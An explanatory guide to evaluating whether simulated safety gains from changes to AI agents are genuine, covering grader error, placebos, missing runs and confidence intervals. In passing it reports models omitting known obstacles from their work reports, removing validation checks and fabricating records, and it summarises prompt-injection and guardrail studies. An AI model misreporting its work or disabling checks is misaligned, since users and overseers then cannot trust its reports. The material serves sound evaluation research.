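# Judging whether a simulated safety improvement from a system change is real

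## What it means to say a change made a system safer in simulation

Developers of AI systems often look for dangerous behaviour in a sandbox, a simulated environment where the system can act without affecting anything real. They might give an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system or an email account) the files of a made-up company and watch whether it deletes something it shouldn't. If it does, they change the system, perhaps by training the model further, rewording its instructions, removing a tool or adding a safeguard. Then they rerun the test, and if failures are rarer, they report that the system is safer. Developers rely on such results when deciding whether to release a model, and outsiders use them to judge how well a developer is managing its risks.

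OpenAI made a claim of this kind on 17 November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement, reports that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added that new instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, also reports that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

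The fault matters because a user who reads that a job is finished has no reason to look for the file the model never found. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, partly over "how it communicates back to the user".

OpenAI measured behaviour under provocation. In a later post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI said the GPT-6.2 tests included one of whether models "conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from completing a task", and described the test settings as "designed to elicit known misbehavior". Such tests are good for comparing two models, or one model with and without an instruction. They do not measure how often an ordinary Codex user gets a report that leaves out such an obstacle, and a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse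 in it than in real use.

"A substantial reduction" is a vague description. It could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 3% to 1%, measured over thousands of runs or a few dozen. A reader should also think differently of the result if the engineers wrote the instructions while looking at the same tests that later showed the drop.

### The office agent

These questions are easier to handle with small numbers, so take an invented case. A company wants an agent to do office work: updating customer entries, filing invoices, correcting addresses. Before letting it near live data, a team sets it to work on a simulated company's records in a sandbox. The team counts one thing as a failure, which is that the agent deletes or alters a record without authorisation. (Real models do this sort of thing. OpenAI sets AI agents to search for misbehaviour in its models, and they have caught models removing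 validation checks that stood in the way, and making up replacement records without telling the user.)

The team writes ten scenarios, each with a request, a set of records and some temptation to overreach. The team runs each scenario twice on each version of the system, because a model may act differently when given the same task again. That makes 20 runs per version. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, marks each run as a failure or not.

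Before the change, 6 of the 20 runs fail. All six come from three scenarios, each of which fails in both of its runs. The team reads the six transcripts (step-by-step logs of what the agent did) and decides to add an instruction telling the agent to leave records alone unless it has explicit permission. It drafts five wordings, tries each one on the same ten scenarios, and keeps the one with the fewest failures. With that wording, 1 of the 20 runs fails, in one of the three scenarios that had failed before.

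| Scenario | Failures before the instruction | Failures with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging duplicate customer entries | 2 of 2 runs | 1 of 2 runs |
| Clearing out old invoices | 2 of 2 runs | 0 of 2 runs |
| Correcting a supplier's details | 2 of 2 runs | 0 of 2 runs |
| The other seven together | 0 of 14 runs | 0 of 14 runs |
| All ten | 6 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 runs |

The failure rate, the share of runs that end in a failure, fell from 30% to 5%. The team can correctly report this as either an absolute or a relative reduction. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates, 25 percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the starting rate, 25/30, or 83%.

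The relative figure usually sounds better, but it doesn't show how common the failure was to begin with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the model drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't give the two rates. If GPT-5.6 Sol drew 2 flags per 100 tasks, halving means about 540 fewer flags over 54,000 tasks. If it drew 2 per 10,000, halving means about five fewer, which could easily be luck.

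### Four steps from a count to a claim

A team that goes from "6 of 20, then 1 of 20" to "the instruction made the agent safer" has taken four steps:

1. The grader scored the runs correctly, so 6 and 1 are the right counts.
2. The true failure rate on these ten scenarios fell.
3. The failure rate also fell on scenarios that the team did not use to make the change.
4. The failure rate will fall in real use.

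Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

Scoring is the easiest part to take for granted. Suppose the grader checks only whether records have vanished. The agent, told to leave records alone, stops deleting entries, but in two runs it overwrites entries with blanks, and the grader passes both runs. The correct count with the instruction is then 3 of 20, and the relative reduction is 50%, not the reported 83%, though the instruction still helped, perhaps everywhere. Large organisations also miss errors in running tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gave the model's scores on HealthBench, the company's test of answers to health questions. OpenAI revised the scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluations.

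Even if the team counts failures correctly, the observed failure rate depends partly on chance. Six failures in 20 runs is an observed rate. The true rate is the share of runs that would fail if the team could repeat the same scenarios forever, so nobody can observe it directly. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It splits a model's score on a question into the average score the model would get if asked the same question infinitely many times, and a random component, which is the difference between that average and the score it actually got.

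The random part can be large when there are only two runs of each version. Suppose the agent fails a scenario half the time, with or without the instruction. Two runs will both fail a quarter of the time and both pass a quarter of the time. So one time in 16, the scenario will fail twice without the instruction and pass twice with it, and the team will credit the instruction with fixing the problem completely. In the office example three scenarios improved together, which is harder to attribute to chance, though working out how much harder takes a calculation.

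Such calculations usually produce a confidence interval or a p-value. A confidence interval is a range around an observed figure, here the fall of 25 points. If people repeated the whole test many times and calculated the range the same way each time, it would contain the true value in, usually, 95% of the repetitions. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular range contains the true value, although people often read it that way. In practice, the width of the range matters most. With few runs the range is wide, and it may include both a large improvement and none.

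A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one the team observed if the change did nothing. The one-in-16 figure above is a simple p-value, about 0.06, for a scenario whose true rate we knew. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 5% chance that the instruction is useless. Calculating that chance also requires an estimate, from before the test, of how likely an instruction of this kind was to work, and a p-value doesn't include one.

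Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. A comparison of 20 runs against 20 has little power. If the instruction halved the true failure rate, from 30% to 15%, the result would usually not be statistically significant, and a team that took this to mean "no effect" would discard a useful safeguard.

Mistaking "no statistically significant difference" for "no difference" does more damage when the question is whether a system has got worse. In an August update on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used "performs comparably" to mean that it found no statistically significant difference from an earlier model. That is a fair reading if the test was big, but a small test may have been unable to detect a difference. OpenAI also reported, in the GPT-6 Astra card, that a worse score in the hate category of an image test was not statistically significant. How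 reassuring that is depends on how many prompts the category contains.

Even if a thousand more runs of each of the ten scenarios confirmed the fall, the instruction might work only on those scenarios. The team wrote it after reading what went wrong in three scenarios. A wording such as "never remove a customer entry because it resembles another" would fix the duplicates scenario but wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a calendar. The team then chose among five wordings by their scores on the same ten scenarios, which favours whichever wording got lucky (statisticians call this the winner's curse).

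Settling this requires held-out scenarios that played no part in designing the change or in choosing between versions of it. More runs of the original ten scenarios are not enough. Anthropic's post treats the goal of a test as estimating the average over a "question universe", all the questions the test might have contained. The questions actually asked can be used to estimate that average if they are something like a random draw from the universe. Once a team has written an instruction from the transcripts of ten scenarios, those ten are no longer a random draw for testing that instruction. An interval computed from them may be calculated correctly and still not estimate the average over the universe.

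OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Attacker models had generated the prompts under instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI pointed out, those earlier models would be expected to score badly. To see how far the new model's robustness generalised, OpenAI took half the prompts in each evaluation from a held-out attacker, whose output it had not used in training. This is a much better test than reusing the training attacker, but its value depends on how much the two attackers differ, and resisting a new attacker model does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would resist a determined person. The office team would face the same problem if it wrote ten more scenarios in an afternoon about the same customers and invoices, because the new scenarios might differ little from the old ones.

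Real use differs from any set of scenarios, including a held-out one. Users phrase requests badly, keep sessions open for hours and store their records in messy ways that testers wouldn't think to invent. The team also wrote its ten scenarios to tempt the agent, and in an ordinary office such temptations may come up once in hundreds of tasks. The 30% and the 5% therefore don't predict rates in real use. OpenAI gives this warning about some of its own tests, which it built around cases that its existing models handled poorly: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

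A team will usually accept that real rates differ from simulated ones and hope that the percentage reduction carries over. If the agent makes unauthorised changes in 0.3% of real tasks, an 83% reduction would bring that down to about 0.05%. But the percentage reduction also depends on the mix of situations. Suppose half of the unauthorised changes in real use come from situations like the ten scenarios, and the other half from situations the scenarios lack, such as two users giving the agent conflicting orders. If the instruction doesn't help in those other situations, the overall reduction in real use is about 42%, even if every earlier step was sound.

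Similar caution applies to the seven scenarios that never failed. Their 14 clean runs before the change and 14 after it are encouraging, but they don't test situations the team did not think of. OpenAI added a clarification like this to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

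## Checking that both versions were tested, scored and counted alike

The fall from 6 failures in 20 runs to 1 in 20 is evidence for the instruction only if nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, and usually something did. A reviewer can find most such differences by reading the test set-up, the list of runs and some of the transcripts. The reviewer should do this before any statistics, because the calculations take the two counts as given.

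### Running the versions under the same conditions

A reviewer should first check exactly what the team ran each time: the model snapshot (a dated version, since a provider can change which model a general name refers to), the tools, the starting records, the time and step limits, and the grader. If the team gave the agent a new search tool in the same week it added the instruction, nobody can tell which change prevented the deletions.

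Timing is also a problem for the office team, which had to run the old version first because it wrote the instruction after reading that version's transcripts. If the provider updated the model in the meantime, the team could mistake the effect of the update for the effect of the instruction. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, a study of how tool design affects agents, warns that a hosted model's behaviour may drift even when researchers record its exact identifier. The team should therefore run the old version again alongside the new one, mixing the runs in random order, so that anything that changes during the test affects both.

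A security experiment by Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, is a good model of how to do this. The agent had to explore a small simulated network, find a value held by one of its services and use that value later. The researchers fixed the order of all 276 runs before starting, and their software always took the next run on the list. The software also used digital fingerprints of the settings and messages to stop the experiment if anyone edited them partway through. The researchers logged whether each message under test had reached the agent, a check that takes little effort but is easy to forget. If the office team's instruction failed to load in some runs, those runs tested the old version.

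Equal limits can still affect the versions unequally. An agent that checks its permissions before every edit takes more steps, so a limit that rarely stopped the old version may often stop the new one. The team should keep the limits equal and report how many runs of each version hit them. Each version should also get the same number of attempts. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a study of whether small coding models can learn from their own errors, withdrew one method's apparent gain of 6 percentage points, which disappeared once every method had the same number of attempts.

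Even a perfectly matched comparison of the old and new versions doesn't establish why the new one did better. Language models are sensitive to incidental features of their prompts, such as length, ordering and layout, so adding any paragraph might change how often the office agent deletes things. To check, the team can test a third version with a placebo edit that resembles the real one but has none of its content. This could be an instruction of the same length, in the same place, about how to format dates.

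Shao and colleagues tested a piece of advice against a placebo. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find the hidden value, apparently because it kept trying to log in to one service instead of looking through the others. The researchers wrote a short message explaining which services were which, and a placebo with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information. They ran the agent on each of 92 versions of the network three times, once with the advice, once with the placebo and once with no message. In the 87 networks where both the advice and placebo runs were valid, the agent found the value in 95.4% of runs with the advice and 65.5% with the placebo.

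In the 85 networks with valid runs of both kinds, the agent found the value in 72.9% of runs without any message and 64.7% with the placebo. The irrelevant message may have made the agent slightly worse, or the gap may be chance. In a five-network pilot, the placebo did better, with four successes to two for no message. Shao and colleagues drew no conclusion from either difference, which seems right. The advice raised the success rate by 23 to 30 points, depending on the comparison, far more than the placebo changed it.

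İşcan gave a small model four more attempts at each of 40 programming problems it had failed. With a prompt built from its past errors, the model passed the visible tests on 10 problems. With a placebo prompt that kept the layout but removed the information, it passed on 12. İşcan also tried putting the error information into the model through further training. The model solved 8 problems with this training, 8 without it, and 10 after placebo training that matched errors to the wrong problems. İşcan counts a change as working only if it beats both the unchanged system and the placebo.

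Why failures fell matters even to a team that only wants fewer of them. Suppose the date-format instruction brought the office agent from 6 failures to 3. Then about half of the improvement came simply from editing the prompt, and the next unrelated edit could undo it. A single placebo is also only one example of an irrelevant edit, so testing two or three different ones, at 20 runs each, would give the team a better idea of how much the failure rate changes whenever someone edits the prompt.

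Placebos also work for changes other than instructions. For a safeguard that blocks actions, the placebo is the same safeguard, still running but with blocking switched off, so that it adds the same delay. If the change removes a tool, the team can remove an irrelevant tool as the placebo.

### Runs that went missing

Some runs never produce a result because the sandbox crashes, the model's provider returns an error, or the agent runs out of time or refuses the task. Teams often drop these runs and start again. This is harmless if the missing results occur at random in both versions, but it biases the comparison if the change itself affects which runs go missing.

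Suppose the office team's table has 20 finished runs with the instruction, but its log has 22 entries. Two runs of "Correcting a supplier's details" hit the time limit, so the team deleted them, ran the scenario twice more and got two passes. The scenario failed every time before the instruction was added, so it matters what the agent was doing when time ran out. It may have been waiting for permission that nobody in the simulation could give, which is neither an unauthorised change nor a finished job. Or it may have been halfway through overwriting the supplier's bank details.

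If nobody can tell whether the two replaced runs passed or failed, the team should report bounds. Setting aside their replacements leaves 18 original runs with known outcomes, including 1 failure, and 2 with unknown outcomes. If both unknown runs passed, the failure rate is 1 of 20, or 5%. If both failed, it is 3 of 20, or 15%, so two unknown outcomes among the 40 runs could lower the relative reduction from 83% to 50%. When f of n known runs failed and m runs are missing, the failure rate over all the runs lies between f/(n + m) and (f + m)/(n + m). The least favourable comparison uses the lower bound for the old version and the upper bound for the new one.

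In the network experiment, seven of the 276 runs stopped partway because of the same software fault. Five were placebo runs, two had no message, and none had the advice. Shao and colleagues did not rerun them. Their original plan had no rule for incomplete runs, so before looking at any outcomes they added one that excluded them, and they disclosed the addition. They then calculated the extreme cases for the missing runs. If all five missing placebo runs had found the value, the placebo would have succeeded in 62 of 92 networks, about 67%, still far below the rate with the advice. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a newer model, they included the rule in the plan from the start.

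Rerunning can also be acceptable. Wang made 7,524 calls to model providers, and 35 failed. Wang resumed the unfinished runs, kept the failed calls on record and never filled in results for them. Rerunning is safe when the fault lies outside the agent, such as an outage at the provider, but not when the agent's own behaviour could have caused the crash, for example by launching a script that never ends. In that case the team would be replacing bad runs with better ones.

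Before testing, the team should write down which faults make a run invalid and whether it will rerun those runs. Somebody who doesn't know which version a run came from should apply the rule. The report should give the number of runs lost for each version, even if the team considers all the losses harmless. Running out of time and refusing a job shouldn't count as faults, because they are things the agent did. The results should record a refusal both as making no unauthorised change and as leaving the job undone.

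### Errors by the grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and its specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it marks as acceptable. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses one real failure in ten, and one with a specificity of 1 never marks an acceptable run as a failure.

Take 100 runs, of which 30 truly fail. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 27 of those 30. It may also flag some of the other 70, and how many depends on one minus the specificity. The observed failure rate is the sum of the two:

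observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms with the true rate on one side gives a corrected estimate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which runs people should label to make that interval as narrow as possible.

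Now suppose the instruction only makes failures harder to detect, and the true failure rate is 30% with or without it. Without the instruction, the agent deletes whole entries, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 1. With it, the agent makes unauthorised edits to fields inside entries instead, and the grader's sensitivity drops to 0.5 while its specificity stays at 1. The observed failure rate falls from 0.9 × 30% = 27% to 0.5 × 30% = 15%, so the team reports a 44% reduction in failures even though the true rate has not changed.

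Dividing each measured rate by the grader's sensitivity gives the true rate if the team uses the right sensitivity for each version. Here, 27%/0.9 and 15%/0.5 both equal 30%. But teams usually check a grader once, on runs of the old version, and then reuse that sensitivity for the new one. Dividing both rates by 0.9 gives 30% before the change and 16.7% after, which makes the false improvement slightly larger and makes it look statistically corrected.

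*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this mistake. It summarises a grader by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that flags good and bad runs equally often has a J of 0. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates by 1/J.

Fiedler tested model graders on answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to multiple-choice exam questions. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one subject, a correction that assumed the grader had the same error rates on both models put the wrong model ahead, with apparent confidence. In a simulation where the two J values differed by 0.3, correcting with shared rates was worse than not correcting. Fiedler recommends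 estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference. One model's answers with and without an instruction will usually be more alike than those of Fiedler's two different models, but a change aimed at particular failures is quite likely to alter how the remaining failures look.

False alarms distort a measured failure rate most when failures are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content that breaks a platform's rules. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of acceptable runs and catches 90% of real failures. If a change cuts the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the observed rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.1%. Most of the counted failures are false alarms, so a tenfold improvement looks modest.

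Evidence from this year suggests that errors of these sizes are common. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well various models tell safe agent behaviour from unsafe. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March, judged completed transcripts correctly about 92% of the time on one benchmark, 91% on another and 66% on a third. These averages don't show whether a grader tends to miss unsafe cases or flag safe ones. AgentDoG, a small model specialised in spotting unsafe agents, recognised 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones, while the general model underlying it recognised 22.2% of unsafe cases and 98.9% of safe ones. By the formula above, an agent with a true failure rate of 30% would have a measured failure rate of about 81% with AgentDoG as grader and about 7% with the general model. Stronger models have come out since, so a team should measure its own grader's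 error rates rather than rely on these figures.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that real customers use to order food and drink from a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check, which included a model grader, decided whether each test conversation passed. People then reviewed the same conversations in full. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the reviewers found. In another, which had 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

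In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described a problem with the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. But its scoring form had boxes only for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalising the reply, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The notes didn't affect the final verdict, because the company had programmed the check to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The result therefore reflects how badly one company had connected its grader more than how well models can judge. Reviewers should follow one known failure all the way from the transcript to the final count.

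Zhang and colleagues also found that the check had a fair chance of catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, but mostly missed problems that depended on several turns. In one such scenario, a customer with items already in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and said to confirm the order anyway. Unauthorised changes by an office agent are also multi-turn problems, since whether a deletion was authorised depends on what the user said earlier.

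The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. If the grader has no false alarms, the formula divides an observed rate of zero by the sensitivity and returns zero, however many failures there were. If the grader also can't detect any failures, the sensitivity is zero and the result is undefined. A team that reports that failures fell to zero therefore needs separate evidence that its grader can detect them. Wang got this evidence by running the scoring code on cases with known failures and cases with none before collecting any results.

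For many failures, a team can check the state of the sandbox when the run ends instead of judging transcripts. The office team could copy the records before each run, compare them afterwards and list every difference that the request didn't authorise. This would also test any claim by the agent that it changed nothing. Wang scored agents from the stored data and a log of events because some of the simulated tools were built to give false reports, such as that an operation had succeeded when it hadn't. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did something similar in a simulated nuclear control room, counting a run as a failure when the simulator registered the loss of a critical safety function, whatever the agents had written.

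State checks miss anything outside the state they compare, such as a customer list that the agent emailed to a stranger or a record that it deleted and later restored. Some failures will still need a reader, who shouldn't know which version produced the run, because people who hope that an instruction works tend to judge borderline cases leniently. To blind the grading, the team shuffles the transcripts and removes the instruction from them. The agent may still give the version away by writing "since I don't have explicit permission, I will leave this record alone", and the same sentence may sway a model grader. Grading the actions with the agent's commentary removed helps with both problems.

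Finally, somebody should read a random sample of runs from each version by hand, including runs that the grader passed. Teams tend to reread only the flagged runs, which reveals false alarms but not missed failures. In the example where the true failure rate stayed at 30%, the grader passed 73 of every 100 runs before the change, including 3 real failures, and 85 after it, including 15 real failures. Someone reading 40 passed runs from each version would expect to find about two missed failures in the old version and seven in the new one. The office team has only 40 runs in all and can read all of them in an afternoon.

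Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the largest batch of the coffee-brand study, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. A second stage of review, designed to refute them, confirmed 85. Zhang and colleagues threw out 22 of the rest as errors by the reviewers or the grader.

### Work left undone and failures of other kinds

An agent that does nothing never makes an unauthorised change. Any safety measure can therefore look better because the agent does less, and a single failure count can't distinguish the two. Suppose the office team goes back to its 40 runs and sorts them by everything that happened:

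| Outcome of the run | Before the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished the job with no unauthorised change | 14 | 11 |
| Made an unauthorised change | 6 | 1 |
| Stopped to ask, where permission really was missing | 0 | 2 |
| Stopped without finishing, though the request gave permission | 0 | 6 |

The instruction still removed five of the six failures, but the agent now abandons six jobs it had permission to do. The number of runs that ended well, counting the two justified questions, fell from 14 to 13. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the harm from a wrongly altered record compares with the harm from an unfinished task. Stopping is sometimes the right outcome, and Wang's study scores a refusal as correct whenever the task's rules call for one.

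Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard, a small model that inspects each action an agent proposes and can block it before it happens. They tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents both malicious and harmless requests. StepGuard cut the agent's score for carrying out malicious requests from 22.8 out of 100 to 3.4, but it also cut completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%, a loss of about a quarter. Another guard, ShieldAgent, would rank first among the guards tested if only harm were counted, because it brought the malicious score down to 1.3, but it left only 18.7% of harmless tasks completed.

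Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that no guard they tested managed a good trade-off on AgentHarm. Their abstract reports a 77.3% drop in successful attacks with a loss of only 2.8 points of useful work, but that average covers two other benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, StepGuard cut successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and useful work rose slightly. On AgentDyn, useful work fell by 6.6 points. A reviewer should ask for the loss on each set of tasks and look most closely at the set that most resembles the intended use.

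To claim that a change did little damage to useful work, a team needs a non-inferiority test. The team first sets a margin, which is the largest loss it could tolerate, say 10 percentage points of task completion. It then measures the difference between the versions and calculates a confidence interval for it. If even the worst end of the interval is a loss smaller than 10 points, the team can say the new version is not worse by more than the margin. If the interval includes losses larger than 10 points, the team hasn't shown this, even if the two versions scored about the same.

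Wang used such a test on a method that shows an agent only the tools that seem relevant to its task, instead of the whole catalogue. This saved about 4,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), but it might have hidden the tool that the agent needed. Wang set the margin at 10 points for how often the right tool turned up. It turned up 1.4 points more often with the new method, with an interval from 0 to 4.2 points. Even the lower end of the interval was no loss, so the method passed easily. Wang fixed the analysis plan before looking at the combined results, but did not register it publicly.

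The team has to set the margin before it sees the interval, because afterward it can always choose a margin that the interval satisfies. The number of runs matters too. Suppose the office team also tries 20 ordinary requests per version, where permission is clear, and the agent completes 18 before the instruction is added and 17 after. The observed loss is only 5 points, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 25 points worse to 15 points better, so a loss of more than 10 points remains quite possible.

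Some safeguards detect problems well but still reduce useful work. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues trained a small model to predict, while an agent was working, whether the agent would fail. The predictor scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step and let it try again, or added a warning. On questions that require combining several facts, the accuracy of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while that of an agent running on GLM-4.7 barely changed.

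Their explanation is a piece of accounting. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

On a set of simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. A trial on 50 tasks estimated that the intervention rescues about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruins about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). That is a gain of 0.89 × 12%, or 10.7 points, and a loss of 0.11 × 56%, or 6.2 points, for a net gain of about 4.5 points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only 40% of the time would lose 29 points. Vasudev and colleagues sensibly suggest running such a trial before deploying any intervention, but an agent that succeeds on one task in nine has only five or six successes among 50 tasks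 from which to estimate d. They measured task completion, but the same accounting applies to safety failures. A fall from 6 failures to 1 could mean that the instruction prevented five failures and caused none, or that it prevented all six and caused a new one.

The new version may also fail in ways that nobody is counting. An agent that is no longer allowed to edit records might export them to a spreadsheet and work on the copy, or it might leave obstacles out of its reports, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in OpenAI's tests. Before the test, the team should list other possible failures and score every run of both versions on all of them. The list will never be complete, which is another reason to read transcripts of the new version's passing runs.

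A result for one model may also not hold for another. In the simulated control room, Lee and colleagues had five agents run a nuclear plant while attackers sent them misleading messages, and compared runs with and without a stack of ten guardrails. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini played the operators, the guardrails cut the share of attacks that disabled a safety function from 27.1% to 20.2%. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the guardrails react to formally stated actions, and Claude more often wrote its harmful decisions as ordinary prose.

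The evidence that the guardrails cause harm is weaker than the evidence that their benefit varies. Each of those percentages comes from roughly 288 attack sessions, and a rise of 2.1 points is well within what chance could produce. In the configuration with the sharpest contrast, the guardrails cut GPT-5.4-mini's lost sessions from 13 of 72 to 1 of 72, while Claude's rose from 24 to 31. Chance could easily explain Claude's rise, but it is hard to explain GPT-5.4-mini's fall that way. The researchers ran each model with a single random seed and warn that the largest differences need repeating.

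Shao and colleagues found a better-supported reversal when they repeated their network experiment on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the same 92 networks and the same messages. The advice had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but harmed the newer model, which found the hidden value in 79.1% of runs with the advice and 98.9% with the placebo. Most of the newer model's failures came at a later stage. It finished the task in only 36% of the runs in which it had found the value, compared with 98% for the older model. The office team should rerun all the arms on any new model before carrying the instruction over to it.

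## Working out what a few runs can show

After these checks, the office team can ask whether the fall from 6 failures in 20 runs to 1 in 20 is more than luck. This section treats the runs as independent, like separate rolls of the same weighted die. That isn't quite true, because the team ran each scenario twice and runs of the same scenario tend to fail together, so the next section drops the assumption. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out with tools. They ran each configuration three times, and they warn that the similarity between those runs made their significance test overconfident. They found differences of 21 to 57 percentage points, with about 252 runs per model and condition, which gave them much more margin for error than the office team has with 20 runs before the change and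 20 after.

### An interval for each failure rate

The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval around an observed rate is:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

Here n is the number of runs. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate would vary if the team repeated the whole test. For 6 failures in 20 runs, the interval goes from 9.9% to 50.1%, which looks reasonable. For 1 in 20 it goes from −4.6% to 14.6%, but a failure rate can't be negative. For 0 in 20 the standard error is zero, so the interval is just 0%, as if 20 clean runs proved that the agent never fails.

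The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The bell curve fits poorly when there are few results or when the rate is close to 0 or 1, and safety tests often have both problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the effect on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Knowing the true rates, they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Statisticians call this share the coverage, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%.

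At 100 items, the textbook interval had a coverage of 92.5%, and it did worse with fewer. Exact calculations for the same set-up give a coverage of roughly 84% with 20 items and 50% with three, mainly because a data set with no failures, or nothing but failures, gives an interval of zero width. These averages overstate the coverage for rare failures, since most of the simulated rates were far from zero. If an agent's true failure rate is 5%, 36% of tests with 20 runs will have no failures, and the interval will miss the true rate in all of them, which leaves its coverage at about 64%.

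Bowyer and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the old one at random, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies among them. Its intervals also contained the true rate less often than they should. If all 20 runs are clean, for example, every data set drawn from them is clean too, so the bootstrap shows no variation in the rate.

They recommend two alternatives. The first is the Wilson interval. The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, while Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates, calculates the standard error that each would produce, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two ends gives, with p for the observed rate and z for 1.96:

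(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 1 failure in 20 runs, p is 0.05, z²/2n is 0.096 and z²/n is 0.192. The centre of the 95% Wilson interval is therefore 0.146/1.192, or 12.3%, and its half-width is 11.4 points, so the interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. For 6 failures in 20 runs, it runs from 14.5% to 51.9%.

The second is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a statement of how probable each true rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable. After k failures in n runs, the updated probabilities (the posterior) follow a standard curve called a Beta distribution:

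Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The middle 95% of this curve is a credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if one accepts the prior.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. If k of n runs fail, its lower end is the true failure rate at which k or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. Statistical software can compute the lower end as the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper end as the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval.

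| Method | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 9.9% to 50.1% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 14.5% to 51.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 11.9% to 54.3% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
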